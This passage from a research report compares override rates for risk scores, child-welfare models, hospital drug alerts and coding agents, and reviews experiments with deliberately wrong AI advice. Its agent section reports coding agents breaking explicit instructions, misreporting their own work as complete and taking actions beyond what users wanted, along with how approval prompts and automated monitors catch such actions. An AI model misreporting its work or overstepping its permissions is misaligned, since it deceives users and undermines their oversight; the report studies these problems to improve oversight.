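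Either pattern alone would widen the gap. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants all receive a low score, and that judges override it for 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white ones. Then 300 Black defendants and 200 white defendants lose the benefit of the low score. Differences between counties could produce the same numbers even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, provided that Black defendants were more likely to live where judges ignored the scores. A statewide override rate of 25% would not show either problem, and the two call for different remedies.

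Albright's finding shows that some racial groups can end up worse off than others with the same score because of how judges use it. It does not establish which overrides were mistakes, because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing and judges may have had good reasons that are not in the data.

Virginia has a similar record for sentencing. In 2003 it introduced a risk score meant to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that judges departed from the advice predictably. Their leniency varied with an offender's age, marital status and employment, and they gave Black offenders longer sentences. The score's influence also shrank over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges had gradually begun approving its advice automatically. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the advice would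 have meant less prison and slightly more reoffending, so whether the judges' overrides did harm depends partly on how one weighs the two.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 62 judges to find out which ones override the algorithm well. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the judges' caseloads are similar. If the defendants a judge releases get into less trouble than those the algorithm would have released, the judge is probably choosing better rather than seeing easier cases.

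Some judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that were missing from the original data, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. They then trained a model to predict the decisions of the successful and unsuccessful judges. Adding these facts made the model's predictions more accurate for the successful judges and less accurate for the unsuccessful ones, so the successful judges apparently used this information consistently.

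The two groups also responded to different facts about defendants. Successful judges were much less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Unsuccessful judges were much more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble. This evidence from 62 judges is not conclusive, but it suggests that a blanket policy on overrides would be unwise, since a ban would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm.

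### A fault in a child-welfare score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score between 1 and 20 from a model that the county had trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. The model estimates how likely a child is to end up in care and how likely the family is to be reported again. The worker sees the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for ending up in care, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label. The worker can then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

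Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the true values, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, and the workers could not tell which from the score alone. De-Arteaga and her colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

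The score changed which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. Among families whose correct score would have given them the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers treated families with the same displayed score differently depending on whether it was correct, so they were not simply following the screen. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed score for ending up in care was more than 12 points too low.

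Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of mistaken mandatory labels by not investigating the family, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. Below the highest scores, whether a score was too high or correct made little difference to their decisions. Workers may easily notice a record of earlier reports that the score has missed, but a file may contain little to suggest that a score is too high.

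The outcomes of the investigations give some support to the workers' judgement. A social worker visits each investigated family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score ended up with services, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence covers only the families that workers chose to investigate, so it can't be used to estimate how many children in danger they passed over.

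The fault is more informative than an override rate because researchers could later identify the wrong scores it produced and compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones. It worked much like a seeded test, but it was unplanned and had real consequences. No agency could ethically run such an experiment with children who might be in danger.

But "wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from what the model should have computed, not that the model had misjudged the child. The fault kept facts out of the model that workers could still look up. If a model has all the right facts but weighs them badly, its mistake may be much harder to see. Overriding a correct label was not always an error, since risk is only one consideration. For instance, the county might have recently investigated the same family.

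The workers also had several advantages: they had heard the call, could search the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about operators who have never run the plant by hand. Workers made up for many wrong scores, but their overrides apparently did not lead anyone to the fault. The researchers think workers might have found it if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records.

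De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a less encouraging case from Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. So people may correct mistakes in one direction but not the other.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect of overseers. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking that governments ask of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges defer too much to risk scores. Both can be right, because a judge who ignores a score half the time is not deferring to it but may still be bad at noticing when it is wrong. Allegheny is evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim, because it shows that trained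 people with their own sources of information can compensate for some errors.

### Hospital alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient, hospital software shows an alert. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the alert. These alerts usually follow fixed rules, and doctors override them far more often than police officers or judges override risk scores. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports that published override rates for alerts in general range from 49% to 96%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026), a review that draws on 75 studies, puts the rate consistently above 90% for warnings about two drugs that interact.

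The usual explanation is alert fatigue. People who see too many warnings, most of them irrelevant or badly timed, gradually start dismissing them without reading them, so they also miss the few that matter. Alruwaili and colleagues report that doctors in British general practice who got more alerts overrode a larger share of them. American hospitals that tailored kidney-related alerts to the patient's situation saw fewer inappropriate overrides.

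In an extreme case, doctors and other prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). There were 101,492 of these alerts that year, or about 280 a day.

Many of the alerts were of little use. Only about one in ten concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy in the patient's file, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% of all cases they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely switch off between 52% and 70% of the alerts, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug.

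But irrelevance can't be the whole explanation. If prescribers were picking out the useless alerts, they should have overridden fewer of the others. They still overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug, and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, the latter amounting to nearly 8,000 overrides in a year. Masud and colleagues consider it possible that most of those alerts were irrelevant for some other reason, such as a very low risk of cross-reaction between two drugs, or that people were clicking out of habit.

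Reviewers can judge whether an override was appropriate in several ways, none of them fully reliable. The easiest is to look at the reason the doctor selected. In Birmingham the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the system's default. Reading the patient's chart takes much longer but is a better method, because it can show whether the patient received the drug and what the doctor knew at the time.

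Masud and colleagues used earlier doses as their test, which can be applied to thousands of alerts at once. But a patient may have received the drug before only because somebody overrode an earlier alert, and an earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. Masud and colleagues cite research that links inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

Massmann and colleagues studied a much smaller set of alerts, about patients' genes rather than their allergies. Some variants of the gene CYP2C9 slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen, which raises the risk of side effects. Sanford Health, an American hospital group, warns doctors who prescribe these drugs to patients with such variants. It issued 2,361 alerts between May 2020 and December 2024, and doctors overrode 37% of them. The researchers counted an override only when the doctor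 went ahead with the drug at the original dose.

The override rate varied widely by specialty. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of alerts, hospital ward staff 14%, orthopaedic specialists 31%, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Some of these groups are small. Emergency doctors, for example, overrode three of 75 alerts.

Differences between patients, rather than greater care by emergency doctors, probably explain much of the gap. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, and 4% when the patient had not. A family doctor renewing a prescription that has helped someone for years has a good reason to continue, while an emergency doctor is perhaps more often starting a new one. Even after the researchers adjusted for earlier prescriptions and other factors, the odds of an override in primary care were 2.7 times those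 elsewhere.

Accepting an alert was not always safer. In about 15% of responses, the doctor ordered another kind of painkiller, such as an opioid, which has its own risks. Many of those patients would probably have received the opioid anyway, because it was part of a standard set of orders.

Prior use made a large difference to override rates at Sanford and almost none in Birmingham. Doctors at Sanford were evidently responding to something about the patient, whether or not they made the best decision each time. Overrides in Birmingham look much more like a routine. This difference appears when rates are compared between kinds of alert within each hospital, but neither hospital's overall rate would have shown it.

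### Comparing the rates

The table gives the rates together. They do not rank the overseers from careless to careful, because each rate counts something different.

| System | Type | Who may override, and how | Override rate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Statistical formula | Police officers, upwards only | 5% | 2014 study | Eticas |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Statistical formula | Validators, in either direction | 5% or less (official's estimate) | Around 2020 | AlgorithmWatch |
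| Pretrial risk score, Dane County | Statistical formula | Judges, in either direction | 30% | First 1,891 cases of the trial | Dyevre and Shahvaroughi |
| "Mandatory" label, Allegheny County | Learned model | Call workers with a supervisor's approval, by not investigating | 34% (43% if the label was wrong) | August 2016 to December 2017 | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Drug-gene alerts, Sanford Health | Fixed rules | Prescribers, by keeping the drug and dose | 37% | May 2020 to December 2024 | Massmann and colleagues |
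| Drug-allergy alerts, Birmingham, Alabama | Fixed rules | Prescribers, by continuing with the order | 98.9% | 2023 | Masud and colleagues |
| Drug-interaction alerts, various hospitals | Mostly fixed rules | Prescribers, by continuing with the order | Above 90% | Studies mostly from 2015 to 2024 | Alruwaili and colleagues |

Most police officers in Spain accepted VioGén's risk level and most doctors in Birmingham overrode their alerts, but both groups may have been choosing whatever let them carry on with their work. An officer who accepts the level can get on with the next task, while raising it creates work. For a doctor in the middle of an order, overriding the alert takes a click and accepting it creates work. At Sanford, the alert removed the drug from the order by default, and doctors overrode far fewer alerts. The two hospitals' alerts differ in too many other ways to credit the default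 alone, but anyone comparing override rates needs to know which choice took less effort.

Override records are good evidence of whether people use a system, how much they differ from one another and in which direction they depart from its outputs. Kentucky's records showed a racial pattern that no test of the score by itself could have found, and Virginia's showed that judges paid less attention to the advice over the years. The records are much weaker evidence of whether people overrode the right outputs. Researchers could address that question in Allegheny because they could recalculate the scores, and Angelova and colleagues could because courts had assigned cases almost at random. The published rates for VioGén and RisCanvi come with no similar way to judge the overrides, so a 5% rate could mean either that the formula is nearly always right or that staff hardly ever check it.

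## Logs of people supervising AI agents

A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug may face dozens of outputs in a few minutes, while a doctor who dismisses a drug alert is responding to only one. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the developer could object to any of these steps. The software logs many of the developer's decisions, so the companies that make agents can count approvals, rejections and interruptions on a very large scale.

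Anthropic has published several sets of figures on its agent, Claude Code. One set, from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions, and each leads to about ten actions. A *turn* is the work that follows one instruction, so a rate per turn and a rate per action can differ by a factor of ten.

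### Five forms of supervision

Users can supervise an agent in several ways, and each leaves a different trace in the logs. A permission prompt makes the agent wait until the user approves or rejects an action. A plan shows the user what the agent will do before it starts, and the user can accept it or send it back. An interrupt button stops the agent in the middle of a turn. A standing rule approves or forbids a class of actions in advance. The user can also review the finished work and decide what to keep.

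| Form of supervision | What the log shows | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Each approval and rejection | Whether the user read the command |
| Plan | Whether the user accepted it | Whether a rejected plan was wrong or the user had a new idea |
| Interrupt button | Each stop | Problems the user did not notice |
| Standing rule | The rule and the actions that ran under it | Whether the user would have approved each action |
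| Review of finished work | Which changes the user kept | The reason for discarding the others |

Standing rules need some care to write because a broad ban can block an action the user meant to allow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow the action, and applies the first match. If a user forbids all commands to Amazon's cloud but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing.

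### Why people challenge plans and approve commands

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. This could be because outputs improved or users became less careful, and standing rules may also have removed some kinds of command from the count. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would separate these explanations.

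The company suspects *approval fatigue*, which is like alert fatigue in hospitals except that it leads people to approve requests rather than override alerts. Developers' own accounts support this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit. One developer complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

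Still, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. Most commands are routine, and a careful user whose agent proposed three bad commands in a hundred would also approve 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99% of the requests it receives, so high approval rates can occur without fatigue. To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, researchers have to plant some, as Anthropic did in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

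Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans put to them. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers one step. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection in a task with 16 prompts would be

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Rejections probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would lower this figure. But comparing 3% directly with 39% still exaggerates how much more often people object to plans than to the work that follows.

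The number of requests also limits how much attention a developer can give each one. Reviewing one plan for five minutes is easy, but doing the same for each of 40 commands would take more than three hours.

The stakes are also easier to see in a plan. A plan describes in ordinary language where the work is heading, while the effect of a command may depend on files the user has never opened. Developers also seem to care most about the direction of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic found a similar division in its logs, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Many users may see commands as the agent's responsibility.

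Timing probably matters too. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task and can easily send it back. A permission prompt comes during the work, perhaps after the user has turned to something else, and the work stops until they answer. Researchers can't separate this effect from the others using the published logs, and people who ask for plans may already be more careful than average.

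Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code review can miss the harm an action causes, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

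### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. If each turn contained ten actions, 9% of turns would mean roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

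Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users checking each action beforehand and so rarely needing to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude.

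The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less and so have more to correct. The interruption rate leaves out rejections, which interruptions partly replace. Suppose a new user's agent makes four requests per turn and the user rejects 3% of them. Over 100 turns, the user rejects 12 requests and interrupts 5 times, for a total of 17 objections. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off interrupts 9 times and has no requests to reject. Total objections fall by almost half even though the interruption rate nearly doubles.

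Many interruptions have little to do with a wrong action. Users stopped the agent to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 19%, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each step.

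The comparison may also reflect which people keep using the agent. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing from the start to let the agent run.

Other evidence suggests that people may not replace approval prompts with equally strict oversight. Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The true figures may be lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards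 to make up for it.

Deciding between the two interpretations would require someone to check a sample of uninterrupted turns for errors, for new and experienced users alike.

### How users remove the prompts

Users can avoid approval prompts by approving a class of commands permanently. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule to allow shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

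Many users made these rules very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the second kind of rule is about as permissive as the first. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of all users who had in effect approved everything in advance could be about a quarter or about half.

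Sixty-two percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

OpenAI has seen the same behaviour with its agent Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and asks for permission to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve a single action or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Others switched to "Full Access" mode, which removes the sandbox's limits.

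People may set a rule allowing a command because they have carefully decided to trust it, or because they don't want to be interrupted. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may result from tiredness or a deadline. A program that learned from such approvals what to allow in future would keep allowing actions that people had approved only out of impatience.

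### What the remaining prompts can't show

When people let an agent run some commands without approval, their override rate on the remaining prompts can rise even as they stop fewer risky actions. For example, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 100 are risky, and a developer rejects 20 of the risky ones. Her override rate is 2%. She then writes a broad rule that lets 800 routine commands and 80 risky ones run without a prompt. Of the 120 commands she now sees, 20 are risky. If she still rejects one in five risky commands, she stops four, and her override rate rises to 3.3%. The other 16 risky commands she would have rejected run without her seeing them.

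A well-chosen approval rule can distort the override rate in the opposite direction. If the supervisor had approved only the 900 routine commands out of 1,000 in advance, she would still have rejected the same 20 risky ones, but her override rate would have risen from 2% to 20%.

The rejection rate excludes sessions without permission checks. If a quarter of sessions have no checks but involve the same commands as the rest, a 3% rejection rate in the remaining sessions means that people reject at most about 2.3% of all commands that would normally need approval. Standing rules lower this figure further.

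The rejection rate in OpenAI's data depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all actions or only those reviewed. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but went instead to the automated reviewer, which rejected seven. That is 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. The unreviewed actions are less worrying than those of an agent whose user has removed all restrictions, because an action inside a sandbox can usually do less damage. Reports on supervision would therefore be more useful if they gave the share of potentially harmful actions that anyone reviewed, as well as the share they rejected.

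### Comparing other agents

Default settings make approval rates hard to compare between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, allows almost everything inside the project folder by default. It asks for approval before going outside the folder, reading files that often hold passwords, or continuing when it seems stuck in a loop. OpenCode users never see many of the routine requests counted in Claude Code's 97% approval rate, so a lower rate would not show that they were more careful.

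Researchers can check the companies' figures against public logs. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They pushed back in words far more often, after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in the public logs it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

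Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what developers object to. They had a language model search 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and it identified 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, for instance by saying that an unfinished task was complete. Some episodes fell into more than one group. About 90% of episodes created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust rather than doing irreversible damage.

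Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and in 91% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. That share is high partly because the method counts a fault only if the developer objected to it in the chat. It misses faults that nobody noticed and those that developers fixed by hand without mentioning them.

Developers also reject much of agents' finished work when they review it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, about 59% of the code that agents wrote made it into the version the developer saved, and developers chose to leave out most of the rest. The share was higher, at 65%, when the agent had written practically all of the saved code, perhaps because the code was better or because developers checked it less closely. For security flaws, a scan supports the second explanation. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.15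 in code that people and agents had written together, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, publishes figures on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). In June 2026, 67% of its cloud agents' pull requests from single-turn conversations were merged, compared with 59% of those from conversations of twelve turns or more. The rest were not all rejected, since a developer may replace a pull request with a better one or leave it open.

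### Automated approval becomes the default

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue by having a model review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's version, Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A separate model checks most other actions against the user's request and a list of forbidden types of action. A quick filter clears most of them, and the model reasons at greater length about the rest. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

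Auto mode began as an option, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers in August, and in October Anthropic promised to email their administrators before any change.

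The new default, auto mode, removes a human check for people who used to read every command. People who had approved everything in advance now get an automated check, because auto mode sets aside standing rules broad enough to let any code run.

Anthropic tested the check on real actions by its employees' agents. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a measure equivalent to a human overseer's false override rate. It caught 83% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. All 52 actions had been rejected by an employee or flagged later, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes that everybody missed.

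Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer on requests that OpenAI's users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer seldom gets in people's way, but if the users approved requests without reading them, the agreement isn't evidence of good judgement.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk across all sessions. If the system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, overall harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

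Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation and its customers depend on. Elsewhere, the logs will now mostly contain the automated check's decisions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, the check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. People will still approve some commands by hand, but the check will already have blocked many of these, so their approval rate won't be comparable with the earlier 97%.

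## Experiments in which the AI is known to be wrong

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which outputs will be wrong. They take cases with known answers, attach correct suggestions to some and wrong suggestions to others, and count how often people override each kind. This gives them both the detection rate and the false override rate, which they can't get from hospitals' override records or coding agents' logs. Often the researchers write the suggestions themselves and tell participants that a computer produced them.

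These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice. Participants usually know they are in a study, no patient suffers from their mistakes, and the supposed AI may be wrong far more often than any product a hospital would buy.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images. Each image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

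| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups overrode about one in five correct suggestions, so experience made little difference to the false override rate. But it made a large difference to how often readers rated an image correctly when the suggestion was wrong. At these rates, the inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced about 71%, compared with 70% if they accepted every suggestion.

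The radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. Unless those images were much harder than the rest, the suggestions caused most of the drop. The radiologists spent less time on each image as the experiment went on, which could mean they were getting practice or checking less.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) and once without. Some marks pointed at harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings,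 but the pattern matches the mammography result.

An AI can also be wrong by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers had no recommendation to reject in those cases, and they apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

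### What doctors would have done without the AI

When a doctor gives the same wrong answer as the AI, the AI may not be the cause, because a misleading case can fool both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) can separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case because it hid the AI's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. A computer chose at random whether the doctor could see the suggestions, which were visible in 140 consultations and hidden in 120.

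When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they could not see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a margin of error from −3 to 37 points, and was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Taken at face value, the raw figures suggest that automation bias accounts for about eight of the 29 matches and that doctors would have made the other 21 mistakes unaided.

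We can make the same comparison for correct suggestions if we assume that the leading suggestion was correct in all the remaining consultations. Doctors' first diagnoses matched it in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. So seeing the AI's suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount whether it was correct (18 points) or wrong (17 points).

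The doctors still did better with the assistant, because it was right more often than wrong. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which one of these was correct rose from 62% to 75%. The gain was largest in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by about eight points, though this was an exploratory analysis. The doctors working alone could not look anything up, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would in a normal surgery. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

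The influence of incorrect advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a computer. In an experiment cited by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Howard and colleagues' face-matching volunteers also followed verdicts from both computers and people.

### Endoscopists who dismissed correct advice

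People also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera. They watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed cancer or its early signs. They did this with and without a real AI system. The table sorts 1,034 pairs of decisions by whether the AI was right.

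| Endoscopist's answer without the AI, then with it | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong, then right | 86 | 5 |
| Right, then wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

The endoscopists' final answer was wrong in 165 of the 880 cases in which the AI was correct, a false override rate of 19%. Their final answer was right in 55 of the 154 cases in which the AI was wrong, a detection rate of 36%. Only a quarter of their 220 overrides were right, well short of the half needed for review to reduce errors. Their accuracy was 69% without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

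Roser and colleagues suggest that if the endoscopists had always followed the AI, they would have been correct in about 16% more cases. The net gain would be smaller, about 11 points, because they would also have been wrong in the 55 cases in which they correctly overrode the AI.

The researchers attribute the 165 wrong overrides to algorithm aversion. The endoscopists did reject advice that was better than their own judgement, but in 154 of these cases they kept the answer they had given without the AI. That could come from giving too little weight to advice from others, which Logg and colleagues found even among people who preferred algorithms. When asked why they disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often said only that it "did not feel right".

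The table also shows that people switched to the AI's answer in 86 of 240 cases (36%) where it was right and their unaided answer was wrong, and in 20 of 70 (29%) where it was wrong and their unaided answer was right. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. As in the Madrid consultations, the AI's advice had some influence, but people were not much more likely to take it when it was correct.

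### Noticing that a system has failed

Overseers may also have to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

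Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants detected 58% of its errors there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. They must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how often they caught its single error.

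Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 reported one.

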